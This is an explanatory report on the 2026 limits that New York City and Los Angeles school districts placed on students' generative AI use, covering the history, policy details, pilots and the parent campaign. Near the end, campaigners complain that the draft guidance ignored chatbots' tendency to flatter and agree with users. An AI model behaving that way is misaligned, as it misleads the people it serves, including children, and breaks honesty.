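# New York City and Los Angeles school districts restrict student AI use, September 2026

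## What did the two districts do about AI before 2026?

New York City and Los Angeles run the two largest public school districts in the United States, with about 1.24 million students between them. In September 2026 both districts cut off much of their students' access to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. New York announced on 2 September that students from preschool through eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) would not use generative AI tools in class for one year. High schools kept a limited set of approved tools. News emerged the same day that Los Angeles had blocked generative AI for students in every grade, though only on district-owned laptops and tablets. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) described both decisions as stricter than most other districts' approach.

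Both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022, but by autumn 2023 they had moved towards allowing it.

### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or other content on request. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If a seventh-grader asks ChatGPT about the fall of the Roman Republic, it writes several paragraphs that the student could hand in as homework, whereas a traditional search engine lists pages that other people wrote.

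A tool is student-facing if students use it directly, as when a ten-year-old asks a chatbot for a hint on a fractions problem. The term excludes software that only teachers or the school office use. A teacher's tool can become student-facing if a district later gives students access. For example, Charleston County, South Carolina, gave its teachers MagicSchool, an AI lesson-planning tool, for 2026-27 and may open it to students later, according to *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

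A district device is a laptop or tablet that the school district owns and manages, such as a Chromebook that a student uses in class. Because the district controls the software on the device, it can install a web filter, a program that blocks chosen sites. It doesn't control the software on students' own phones.

1:1 ("one-to-one") screen time is time when one student works on one computer or tablet. Second-graders each clicking through a reading exercise on their own device are having 1:1 screen time, but a class watching a science film on one shared screen is not. American schools also use "1:1" for the policy of giving every student a device. That policy is now nearly universal, according to *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), a membership body for the officials who run school technology.

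### Size and control

New York City's public schools had 863,100 students in a preliminary November 2026 count, down 2.6% in a year, according to Gould's *NYC public school enrollment drops yet again, even as some schools overflow* (2026). That count includes the city's programmes for two-, three- and four-year-olds. Kindergarten through twelfth grade alone had about 766,900 students at the end of October, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC schools shed 23,000 students, forcing officials to weigh closures, mergers* (2026). The larger count is the relevant one for the AI policy because the ban begins with 2-K, the programme for two-year-olds. Accounts of the New York decision often give a figure of more than 900,000, which was correct two years earlier. NYC Public Schools' *NYCPS Data at a Glance* lists 906,248 students and 1,597 schools for 2024-25.

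The Los Angeles Unified School District expected 378,000 students in 2026-27, from transitional kindergarten (a California grade for four-year-olds) through twelfth grade, according to LAist's *LAUSD students head back to school*. The district counted 392,654 the year before, down from 409,108, and blamed the fall partly on immigration raids, according to LAist's *LA Unified loses students across the district as immigration sweeps intensify*. The California Department of Education's *Largest & Smallest Public School Districts* lists a much higher figure for 2025-26, 497,105 students. The gap of more than 100,000 probably comes from charter schools, which receive public money but run themselves, and which the state tends to count under the district that authorised them. The Los Angeles block works through the district's own devices, so the lower count is a better guide to how many students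 it affects.

The two cities govern their schools differently. In New York, the mayor alone selects the chancellor, who runs the system. Mayor Zohran Mamdani chose Kamar Samuels at the end of 2025, according to Chalkbeat's *Mamdani names Kamar Samuels as NYC schools chancellor* (2025). Mamdani had campaigned on giving up mayoral control, but he dropped the idea shortly before taking office and then won a two-year extension of that control from state lawmakers.

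The mayor also appoints 13 of the 24 members of the Panel for Educational Policy, which votes on contracts, school closures and major policy changes. Parent leaders select five members, the five borough presidents appoint one each, and the mayor picks the chair from a list supplied by state lawmakers. Mayoral appointees usually vote as City Hall wishes, but since 2022 a mayor cannot remove them merely for voting against it. According to Chalkbeat's *Mayor Zohran Mamdani names 13 school board members, cementing control* (2026), the panel under the previous mayor, Eric Adams, defied City Hall more often than earlier panels had, and it had already shown scepticism about AI. Because schools get much of their classroom software through contracts, the panel's vote on them gives it practical influence over AI in schools.

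Los Angeles voters elect a seven-member school board to staggered four-year terms, according to Ballotpedia's *Los Angeles Unified School District*. The board hires a superintendent to run the schools, and no mayor plays an equivalent role to New York's. In June 2026, the board unanimously appointed Andrés Chait, who had spent nearly three decades in the district. His predecessor, Alberto Carvalho, who was superintendent for most of the events described below, had resigned three days earlier, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Taps Interim Chief as Superintendent 3 Days After Carvalho’s Resignation*.

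### The blocks of 2022-23

Los Angeles acted before New York City, blocking ChatGPT on all district networks and devices in December 2022. The district took this precaution to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted", according to its statement in Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. Seattle blocked the chatbot on all school devices the same month. Its spokesman told GeekWire that the district does not allow cheating, requires original work from students, and blocks other "cheating tools".

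New York's education department confirmed its own block of ChatGPT on 3 January 2023 and gave broader reasons. A spokesperson cited harm to student learning and concerns about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's output, and said the tool might give quick answers but did not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. Chalkbeat reported in *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* that the block applied to teachers as well as students. Schools could request access to study the technology, however, and students could still open ChatGPT on personal devices away from the school network.

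Baltimore County (a separate district from the city of Baltimore, though news reports often drop the "County") had also blocked ChatGPT on student devices and browsers earlier in the school year, without changing any policy, and Oakland, California, blocked it too. Medill on the Hill's *Worries about plagiarism and ChatGPT may be overblown, experts say* (2023) attributes the New York, Baltimore County, Oakland and Seattle blocks to fears of cheating and plagiarism. That explanation fits Seattle but fits New York less well, since the department's public statement was about learning, safety and accuracy and did not mention cheating.

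Many large districts did not block ChatGPT, even at the height of the alarm. Chicago, Philadelphia, Prince George's County in Maryland and Jefferson County in Kentucky all told Chalkbeat in January 2023 that they had left it open, in some cases while they reviewed it. Cobb County in Georgia suggested that a skilled teacher could use it to help students develop critical thinking.

Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech, a New York high school, thought the blocks were bad teaching. He told Chalkbeat that people had said the same things about Google fifteen or twenty years earlier, and that a class could start with a ChatGPT essay and work out how to improve it. He thought the chatbot threatened only assignments in which students write to a formula for points. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose argued that the blocks would not work, because students had their own devices and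 more chatbots were coming. According to GeekWire's summary, he suggested treating ChatGPT like a calculator, allowed for some assignments and not for others.

### The reversals

New York reversed its block on ChatGPT after about four months. David Banks, then the chancellor, announced the change in a May 2023 essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He played down the block, pointing out that it had only put ChatGPT on a list of restricted sites that schools could ask to have opened, along with YouTube, Netflix and Roblox. But he conceded that "knee-jerk fear" had led the city to overlook what the technology could do for students and teachers.

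Banks mainly argued in the essay that schools should teach students about generative AI because they would live and work in a world where understanding it was crucial. He also argued that the technology would widen existing social gaps unless its benefits were spread evenly. Some teachers, he reported, had already started using AI without waiting for permission. At one middle school in Queens, students asked ChatGPT questions, checked whether its answers were accurate, and debated prejudice in AI systems, while their teachers tried using AI for lesson plans and grading. Banks promised schools a toolkit for discussing AI, examples of successful use, and a shared collection of what teachers had found.

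He cited no study showing that chatbots helped children learn, just as the department had cited none in January showing that they did harm. ChatGPT was about six months old, and both decisions were judgements about a product that few people in schools had used for long.

On 4 October 2023, New York City announced an AI Policy Lab, which it would run with the nonprofit InnovateEDU. The lab was to be the hub of a network of roughly fifteen districts. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) lists the questions it would take up, including privacy and cybersecurity, whether teachers should plan lessons with AI, what to tell parents, and whether students could ethically use ChatGPT for assignments. New York promised to share the lab's work with any district that wanted it.

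Klein's article also includes a more practical reason to move on from blocking. Keith Krueger, who heads the Consortium for School Networking, said AI was by then probably in almost every product that districts already bought. If so, blocking one website missed most of the problem, and districts needed rules for choosing and questioning suppliers. But New York was slow to produce rules for classroom use. The city published draft guidance in March 2026, almost two and a half years after announcing the lab, and shelved it after protests.

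Los Angeles changed direction more gradually, and its superintendent made fairness his main argument. In August 2023 Carvalho told the *New York Times* that children with their own devices and unfiltered internet at home were already benefiting from chatbots. "Students who depend on district devices and connectivity are restricted," he said, in remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT’s Place in the Classroom*. The same argument applies to the 2026 block, which also covers only district devices.

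Carvalho said a more open policy was coming. In April 2024 the district issued guidelines under which it would screen AI tools for data privacy and teachers would get parents' consent for specific apps. Around the same time it launched its own chatbot, "Ed", which it shut down three months later. Mills Rodrigo writes that by September 2025 only students aged 13 and over who had signed a responsible use policy could use AI in class.

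### What most districts allowed by 2026

By then outright bans had become rare nationwide. Between January and March 2026, 607 district technology leaders answered the CoSN survey, which covered their districts' general approach to AI.

| District's approach to AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the use | 31% | 41% | 49% |
| Embrace it | 22% | 30% | 30% |
| Not yet defined | 40% | 27% | 19% |
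| Ban it | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Not sure | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Most of the change came from districts that previously had no position. Over the same period, the share of districts with some written guidelines on AI rose from 57% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

These figures are limited because the question about approach did not separate students from staff, or young children from teenagers. A district that gave AI to its office workers and kept it from every child under ten could truthfully answer "depends on the use". Also, the respondents' job is to supply schools with technology, so they may see their districts as more welcoming of AI than a parent or teacher would.

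Britten (2026), in *Study*, came closer to measuring what students were allowed to do. She read the published policies of 122 districts and individual schools in 38 states and sorted them into five levels. The largest group, 54, let students use AI only when a teacher expressly allowed it. Another 34 had a formal framework with approved uses, four promoted AI, 21 restricted it tightly, and nine prohibited it. Those nine make up 7.4% of the sample, well above the 1% in the CoSN survey, but the two figures are hard to compare because Britten's sample was not random and her strictest category included policies that treat any use of AI as plagiarism, which a technology director might not consider a ban.

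By either count, the usual American rule was permission with conditions, and in practice the teacher often set the conditions. But in a 2026 Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo cites, only 18% of teachers said school administrators had given them any formal guidance on using AI tools, so a district can evidently have guidelines that few of its teachers have received.

Conditions varied widely among the larger districts. Chicago encouraged students to use AI as a "co-pilot" and to double-check its output, but its list of approved products included neither ChatGPT nor Claude. Miami-Dade, in Florida, offered Gemini to its high school students before it had published any classroom rules. In Houston, students aged 14 and over could use approved tools with their parents' consent and their teacher's permission, while younger students could use pre-approved tools for class assignments under staff supervision.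 New York's September 2026 ban divides students at nearly the same age, but it forbids the supervised use that Houston allowed younger students.

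## What does New York City's policy say?

New York City's policy limits generative AI and individual screen time, and it applies only to the 2026-27 school year. Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels announced it eight days before classes began. The rules appear in the NYC Mayor's Office press release *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) and on a policy page for families on the New York City Public Schools website. The main rules are the same in both documents, but some numbers differ.

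| | 2-K to grade 2 | Grades 3-5 | Grades 6-8 | Grades 9-12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-facing generative AI | None | None | None | Supervised career courses and five pilots |
| Companion chatbots | None | None | None | None |
| AI literacy lessons | No modules | No modules | No modules | Two compulsory 45-minute modules a year |
| 1:1 screen time in class | None | Recommended maximum of 30 minutes a day | Recommended maximum of 45 minutes a day | No limit |

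Nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system, are in eighth grade or below.

### The ban through eighth grade

New York City Public Schools bars all software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K through eighth grade. This includes general chatbots and any tutor inside a reading program that composes its own replies to the child. Other kinds of AI remain available. For example, students can still use a maths program that predicts which fractions problem a child will find hard and picks it from a bank that people wrote. The program counts as AI under the district's broader definition, but it isn't generative because it creates nothing new.

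The district's reason is that generative AI "can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning" at these ages. At the press conference, Mamdani compared AI to cooking, saying a six-year-old is too young to use a stove safely but a sixteen-year-old is ready to learn. His comparison supports having an age limit, but not any particular age. Samuels came closer to explaining why the ban stops at high school, saying that AI is part of the workforce those students are about to enter. Both remarks are in the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

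The city also bans companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, in every grade. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026), an analysis by the civic technology group BetaNYC, notes that officials gave this rule one sentence and no explanation. The district's policy page does not mention companion chatbots. BetaNYC also lists ChatGPT, Claude and similar services as blocked in every grade.

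Neither document describes lessons about AI for students below ninth grade. In a statement in the Mayor's Office release, Council Member Gale Brewer welcomed "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8", but officials announced no such lessons. BetaNYC noticed the mismatch and thought the lack of lessons made sense during the ban but would leave a gap as soon as it ends, which the city's existing computer science curriculum would only partly fill.

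The rules also apply to community organisations that teach in district buildings during school hours, and to outside preschools that the district pays to take children. After-school providers will instead get guidance in line with the policy.

### What high school students may do

Every high school student must complete the two literacy modules, which take 90 minutes in total and cover how AI works, data privacy, bias, and appropriate uses of AI in school. Students who use AI in a career course or a pilot must also take a longer literacy course, but the district has not stated its length.

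In career and technical education and other job-preparation courses, students may use AI tools that the work calls for under a teacher's supervision. The district does not set a weekly limit on this use or cap the number of students who take part.

The five pilots have tighter rules. The table gives the weekly time for each student.

| Pilot | What students do | Mayor's release | District's policy page |
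|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely, analyse texts and support claims with evidence in English classes | At most 15 minutes | 15 minutes, in one activity |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths and explain their reasoning | At most 20 minutes | 20 minutes in class, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Do guided practice on texts or videos that the teacher chose | 10-20 minutes, once or twice a week | 20-40 minutes |
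| Playlab | Use AI applications made for a specific assignment, and examine AI output for bias and reasoning | At most two assignments per marking period, with no figure in minutes | 45 minutes, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Identify a community problem and develop an AI solution over a semester | One class period | One class period |

The district describes Brisk sessions of 10 to 15 minutes once or twice a week, which total 10 to 30 minutes, but it gives the weekly total as 20 to 40. More importantly, the Mayor's Office presented the times for Quill and Edia as maximums, while the district lists all five as "examples of expected dosage". Mamdani told reporters that no pilot would exceed 45 minutes a week. A class period in the Intel pilot meets that limit only if it lasts 45 minutes or less.

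Mamdani also said that "none of these programs are chatbots". But *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reported that some of them include chatbots to help with reading, maths and grammar. Mamdani may have meant general-purpose chatbots, since he then ruled out ChatGPT and Claude. Still, a program that answers a student's messages about a maths problem is a chatbot in the ordinary sense, even if it won't discuss anything else.

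At most 50,000 students, all in general education classes, may take part in the pilots, with no more than five classes at any high school. The NYC Mayor's Office described 50,000 as about 5% of all public school students, but only high school students can join. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) gives the share of high school students as roughly 17%. The 50,000 does not include students who use AI in career courses.

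The limit of five classes per school could keep the pilots well below the overall cap of 50,000 students. If each class has 30 students and no student is in two of the classes, a school could enrol 150, so about 333 schools would need to run all five classes to reach the cap. The district allows each student to join only one pilot. Both caps come from the mayor's release and do not appear on the policy page.

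The district says it looked for tools that had passed its privacy review and that support writing or maths while leaving the thinking to the student. It also wanted some tools that show teachers how to build their own AI tools, and others that support student projects. None of these criteria requires evidence that students who used a tool learned more. The district does argue that while a teacher works with one small group, the software can give the other students help "that a worksheet cannot provide".

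Mamdani set a stricter standard for younger students, saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The pilots could produce independent evidence about older students, but only if the district decides what to measure and finds similar students outside the pilots for comparison. In late October, the district was still developing what it called a "limited evaluation plan".

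### Screen time and the exceptions

New York City Public Schools prohibits 1:1 screen time through second grade. It recommends, but does not require, a limit of 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes a day in grades 6 to 8. High schools have no limit.

Teachers in any grade may still use a smart board, computer or tablet to lead a whole class or a small group. For individual use, the district wants direct supervision and a clear instructional purpose. Education Department officials argued in a presentation that routine individual screen use can crowd out play, social interaction and hands-on work, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC to ban student AI tools in 2-K through 8th grade*. Some districts allow devices from third grade partly because state testing starts then and students increasingly take the tests on computers, Chalkbeat explained.

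The AI rules and screen limits do not apply to assistive technology, meaning devices or software that a student with a disability needs to learn or communicate, if it is part of the student's IEP or 504 plan. These legally binding plans set out the support the student must receive, and the district has to provide the technology they require regardless of its own policy. Ailish Brady, Mamdani's education adviser, gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy who write whole papers with eye-tracking software, which they may use for as long as they need. If a tool is not in a student's plan but might help, Brady said, teachers can discuss it with the school's IEP coordinator.

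Students who are learning English also keep the tools they need. Brady gave the example of Hello, an app the Education Department created to translate between teachers and students or parents.

The screen limits have further exceptions:

- assessments, such as the reading and maths tests that schools use to track progress;
- learning outside school, such as remote instruction days;
- centrally approved instruction, such as e-books, robotics, coding and simulations.

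BetaNYC lists e-books and coding software among the items exempt from the whole policy, but the district's page exempts them only from the screen limits. Under the district's wording, time with an e-book does not count towards a third-grader's recommended limit of 30 minutes a day, but an e-book with a built-in generative AI tutor would still break the AI ban. These exemptions could cover much of what a class does on its devices, so a student might spend well over 30 minutes a day on a screen without the school exceeding the recommendation.

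### Permitted minutes for three students

The table shows what the rules mean for a second-grader, a fifth-grader and a ninth-grader in the Quill pilot. It assumes a school year of 180 days, or 36 five-day weeks, and leaves out the exceptions.

| Student | Generative AI per week | Generative AI per year | 1:1 screen time per week | 1:1 screen time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-grader | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
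| Fifth-grader | 0 | 0 | 150 minutes, recommended maximum | 90 hours, recommended maximum |
| Ninth-grader using Quill | 15 minutes | 9 hours | No limit | No limit |

The ninth-grader also takes the 90 minutes of literacy modules and the longer course for pilot students. With Edia instead of Quill, the year's total would be 12 hours, and at Mamdani's maximum of 45 minutes a week it would be 27 hours. These totals assume the pilot runs all year, so a student whose school joined halfway through the year would get about half as much. A classmate in neither a pilot nor a career course would take the modules but have no approved use of generative AI in other lessons.

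### What staff may do with AI

Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, and other staff may use it for operational tasks. They must use approved tools and take responsibility for the accuracy and quality of the results. Young children can therefore receive AI-written material despite the ban. For example, a fourth-grade teacher can ask a chatbot for a worksheet on photosynthesis, correct it and hand out copies, but the students can't use the chatbot themselves.

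The district forbids staff to use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour or making decisions about students, including placement, promotion and graduation. Qualified professionals must write special education documents themselves, and only qualified staff may provide counselling, therapy or help in a crisis.

These rules are older than the ban on student use. Samuels said in September that the guidance for teachers had not changed since March. That month, the city encouraged teachers to "explore" AI for planning lessons, according to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*.

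### The ERMA software review

Any software must pass a review called the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA) before a school can use it with students. News 12 New York described the review as a 10-step process. It checks whether the supplier meets the state's student privacy law, Education Law 2-d. The supplier must sign an agreement on how it will handle student information, explain what data it collects and how it protects that data, and meet recognised security standards.

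ERMA does not yet check software for algorithmic bias, for its effect on equity, or for how well it teaches. New York City Public Schools acknowledges this and says it is committed to building the capacity to evaluate all three. ERMA approval of a maths tutor should mean that the company has met the district's privacy and security requirements, but it does not show that the tutor improves students' maths or works as well for children still learning English.

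The NYC Mayor's Office has promised a much broader review, in which the city will examine every technology tool in its schools and bar any that is not "mission-critical to learning". Reviewers are to consider ethics, earlier research, user feedback and evidence of instructional impact. The review would cover much of what ERMA leaves out, but the policy page gives no timetable for it.

The district froze new purchases for nearly two months over the summer. When it lifted the freeze on 2 September, it added a review by its technology, legal and contracts teams for any software request under $25,000. Deputy Chancellor Lindsey Oates warned principals that the reviews would "take some time", Chalkbeat reported.

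Staff can log in to a district portal to check whether a tool is approved. Parents have to ask the principal which AI tools their child's school uses, and BetaNYC found no public directory of tools by school. The policy page directs parents with concerns to the school, its leadership team or the local Community Education Council, but it doesn't describe a formal appeal process.

### Since September

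The city began with software it already had. Mamdani said on 2 September that the city would discontinue more than 38 programs or disable their AI features, but he did not name the programs. Education Week (2026) reported that the district would turn off the AI components on school-issued devices and drop any product whose AI it could not disable.

The public waited seven weeks to learn which AI tools the city had barred from schools. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the list on 23 October, after its reporters had spent more than a month asking for it. The 38 products include widely used reading and maths curriculums, assessment tools, and a chatbot that the Education Department developed itself.

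Several of the companies told Chalkbeat that their products did not contain the kind of AI the city prohibits, and that they did not know why officials had flagged them. On the day of the announcement, Brady had said that the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt would turn off the AI in its digital reading curriculum, but a company spokesperson replied that its elementary curriculum, Into Reading, had no student-facing AI. A few companies have since switched off their AI features and received permission to continue. The department said in October that it was working with companies to find out whether they could disable the features.

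The pilots have moved slowly. On 9 September, the day before classes began, the city had not yet chosen the schools, according to Gould. Any high school could apply. In late October the policy page still described the application process and did not name participating schools or give student numbers. By then AIM for NYC, the coalition that had campaigned for a two-year moratorium, had petitioned the mayor and chancellor to call off the pilots (*Cancel the High School Pilots*).

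As of 28 October, the grade bands, screen limits and five pilots on the policy page still matched the September announcement. Only the details of the pilots' weekly minutes differed.

A new advisory body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, is to assess the moratorium and the pilots and recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. The city plans to include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. In the mayor's September release, Assemblymember Robert Carroll and Julie Samuels said they would serve on an advisory panel or task force, evidently this one. Carroll chairs the state Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology, and Samuels heads the technology industry group Tech:NYC. In late October the district said it was still "forming" the Coalition, and it had not yet launched the group's website.

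The Coalition has about half a year to do its work, and its report is due before the school year ends. It may also have little to compare the results with. Chalkbeat reported that city officials admitted in September that they had little hard data on how much AI the city's schools were using, and that they declined to release the results of a survey that had asked schools about it. Mills Rodrigo writes that campaigners for a moratorium also objected to the lack of metrics for evaluating tools. Mamdani has said that he will extend or amend the policy based on its results, but the city has not said which results would lead to either.

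## Why did New York City change course during 2026?

In March 2026, New York City Public Schools published draft guidance that allowed students to use AI for research and creative projects and set no general minimum age. By early September, Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels had banned generative AI through eighth grade. In the months between, parents and teachers campaigned for a longer and wider pause, and more than half of the City Council came to support them. Samuels said he had misjudged how little families trusted the school system and its software suppliers.

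### The traffic-light guidance

The district released its draft on 24 March, less than three months after Samuels became chancellor. Officials sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colour. Red uses were prohibited, yellow uses called for caution, and staff could go ahead with green uses. The table combines examples from Gould (2026), in *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*, from Government Technology, and from Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*.

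| Colour | Examples |
|---|---|
| Red | Grading, discipline and promotion decisions; special education plans; counselling; surveillance; training AI models on student data |
| Yellow | Students' own use of AI; finding trends in student data; critical messages to families |
| Green | Exploring lesson ideas; planning units; organising information; scheduling; drafting routine messages |

Some uses were hard to classify. Gould listed translation as green, but the list in BK Reader's *NYC sets limits on AI use for teachers* rated translating bilingual teaching material yellow and required qualified staff to check the result.

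The BK Reader list has only two sentences on student use. Students could use AI for "research, exploration, and creative projects" if they had a teacher's guidance, evaluated the output critically and worked in an "age-appropriate context". The district did not define "age-appropriate", so individual teachers had to decide what it meant. A fourth-grade teacher who wanted her class to ask a chatbot about volcanoes, for example, would have had to decide whether that suited nine-year-olds, and another teacher could have read the same two sentences and refused.

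Officials had not yet written the advice that might have helped her. They were still drafting separate guidance for elementary, middle and high schools, and a guide to designing lessons in which AI supports students' thinking instead of replacing it. Remapping Debate's *NYC DOE* (2026) noted that advice on homework and on "cognitive offloading" (letting a tool do one's thinking) was also "under development". All of this was due in a fuller "playbook" in June. In the meantime, one firm rule barred students from using AI to complete graded assignments or misrepresent who had written their work, according to a summary in *Tragedy at LaGuardia Airport*, a Brooklyn Eagle daily newsletter.

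The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, in *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026), objected that the district had left most uses to teachers' judgement "without giving them clear direction". It also said the draft contradicted itself by ruling out AI for deciding student placement in one place and letting teachers or students override AI's placement decisions in another. Another group campaigning against the draft wrote in its newsletter, *The City's AI Guidance Throws Kids to the Wolves*, that the draft seemed designed to shift responsibility for any harm from the mayor and the technology companies onto educators and schools.

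BetaNYC's *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026) later described the March guidelines as having "restricted nothing". That is close to true for students, but it discounts the red list, most of which remains in the current rules for staff.

### The campaign for a two-year pause

Opposition began before the draft existed. In October 2025, AI contracts failed at the Panel for Educational Policy after parents, a teacher and a student spoke against them, according to NYC Public School Parents (2025), a blog by Leonie Haimson. Haimson runs the advocacy group Class Size Matters, co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, and sat on the district's advisory working group on AI.

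She also wrote the campaign's petition, which began collecting signatures that October. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson asked the city to sign no new contracts for products or curricula that use AI, and to pause existing products that students use directly or that mine their data, including AI built into a curriculum. The request covered every grade. During the two years, the city would work out how to assess the effects on learning, privacy and the environment before allowing the products in classrooms. Over 200 groups and experts signed a letter from Fairplay, a child advocacy group, that called for a five-year moratorium, according to NYC Public School Parents (2026).

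The petition had about 1,400 signatures when the draft came out, more than 2,200 by mid-April and more than 3,000 by late May. Those numbers are small for a system with over 860,000 students, and the campaign's influence probably came more from the groups behind it than from the signatures.

Many of those groups belonged to the AI Moratorium Coalition, or AIM, which rejected the draft on the day of its release. AIM Coalition's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* (2026) names among the coalition's members Climate Families NYC, the Alliance for Quality Education, and the technology group of the city's Democratic Socialists of America, the organisation to which Mamdani belongs. Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, founded by Kelly Clancy, was also a member.

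The coalition also included MORE-UFT, a caucus within the city's teachers' union, the United Federation of Teachers. The union's leadership was friendlier to the draft. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, gave a supportive statement for the district's announcement, saying that school communities wanted "common-sense guardrails".

On 16 April, the coalition rallied at City Hall and asked Mamdani to overrule his chancellor. Protesters handed their petition to an adviser to the first deputy mayor, according to Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. It made sense to appeal to the mayor because he controls the school system and some of the people asking were his supporters. Politico's *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026) reported that the Alliance for Quality Education had endorsed him for mayor.

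### The arguments over the draft

Both sides accepted that nobody knew how AI would affect children in the long run. District officials wrote in the draft that they would not wait "for certainty that may never come". They reasoned that young people were already using AI and that a school system without guidance was leaving them to manage alone. "What we cannot do is allow our fear to make us paralyzed," Samuels told Gould. The campaigners, citing the same uncertainty, wanted schools to stop using AI until the city had built protections.

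Their central worry was that children who rely on AI to think for them would not develop their own skills. Haimson cited research, including an MIT experiment on brain activity during essay writing. Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor who now heads Bank Street College of Education, gave an example from a Bronx classroom where students were using an AI tutor to turn fractions into decimals. Many eventually got the right answer, he said, but few showed that they understood the idea, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to spend much time with any of them. This is only one person's account of a single lesson.

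Samuels thought AI could help students who were behind in reading and English learners who needed material at their level. Another former official, Dan Weisberg, argued that it could help teachers find the students furthest behind, work out what they were missing and design extra lessons. Much of what Weisberg described is teachers' work, so a ban on student-facing tools need not prevent it.

The campaigners also objected on privacy grounds. Haimson argued that most AI programs break state law by collecting students' information for commercial purposes. She pointed to Amira, a reading tutor that records children's voices. The state Education Department had advised schools not to collect biometric data (physical traits, such as a voice, that can identify a person) without input from parents, but she said Amira was widely used without that input. The district replied that it vetted all AI software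 for privacy and safety. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy said this vetting amounted to vendors ticking boxes, and cited data breaches that had exposed the personal information of more than a million students.

Parents could not easily check the district's assurance, because officials would not tell the working group which approved AI products schools were using. Officials said they had signed non-disclosure agreements with the vendors. But BetaNYC found seven of the department's AI tools, with vendors named, in a report the city had published for 2025, so the agreements evidently did not rule out all disclosure.

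This secrecy fed suspicion about the companies' influence. The district's AI Advisory Council included Google, OpenAI and other companies that hoped to sell to city schools. In the week of the City Hall rally, at least 18 senior school officials attended an education technology conference in San Diego that Google co-sponsored, according to NYC Public School Parents' *While we rally for a moratorium on AI, DOE officials mingle* (2026). The trip does not show that a vendor shaped the guidance, but officials went to meet the industry while parents were complaining that nobody would listen to them.

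The two sides also disagreed about who had helped write the draft. New York City Public Schools (2026) described a year of "close partnership" with several bodies, including a data privacy working group. Haimson's coalition said members of that group and of the AI working group never got to comment on the text before its release. Thomas Sheppard, who chaired one of the privacy group's subcommittees, said in the district's announcement that he was pleased with how it had worked with parents. Both accounts could be true if officials consulted people during the year but didn't show them the final text before releasing it.

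Campaigners also warned about mental health, citing lawsuits over suicides and cases of children forming romantic attachments to chatbots. The district had put AI counselling on the red list, but the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy complained that the draft did not mention chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users.

The environmental argument was the hardest to connect to a school rule. Haimson wrote that data centres use large amounts of electricity and drinking water, and that the country's largest school system should not add to the demand, but her figures covered the whole industry and she did not estimate the schools' share. Her point about money concerned the city more directly. She argued that it could spend what it paid for software on smaller classes or childcare.

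### The panel meeting of 29 April

The campaign's first visible wins came in the last week of April. Samuels withdrew his proposal for the city's first high school focused on AI days before the Panel for Educational Policy was due to meet. Opponents still filled the meeting. More than 100 people testified about AI, and most of them opposed any use of it in class, according to Asmar, a Chalkbeat reporter. One parent complained that the city called AI inevitable but would not say which applications their children were using. The meeting ran from 6pm on 29 April until 1am, according to Fairplay's *A week inside New York City*.

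The panel then voted down a contract with Age of Learning, whose software teaches reading and maths to children from pre-kindergarten to second grade. Three company representatives, including the owner, had come to defend it. According to NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026), the contract description stated that it contained "no AI products" but also mentioned an optional AI feature that recommended activities based on students' test results with the names removed. Haimson asked how a company could personalise anything for a child it could not identify. Software can track a child by a code number, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. But the description did contradict itself, and the panel had little reason to side with the company.

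Haimson and others also spoke against the school construction plan that night, but the panel passed it easily. On AI, by contrast, several panel members already shared the speakers' doubts, including both student members. Debra Altman, the parent member from Staten Island, thought excessive screen time was a bigger problem than AI and wanted a resolution like the one the Los Angeles school board had just passed. The September policy would limit both screen time and AI.

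### From "missed the mark" to a ban

Public comment on the draft closed on 8 May with more than 6,000 responses, 48% from educators and 42% from parents. On 26 May, Samuels told an audience at Bank Street College, "We missed the mark". He said that when he took over in January, the department's attitude had been that AI was here and it needed to figure it out. He had expected families to fear the technology, but he found anger and a lack of trust in institutions, data security and education technology companies. His remarks appear in Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026).

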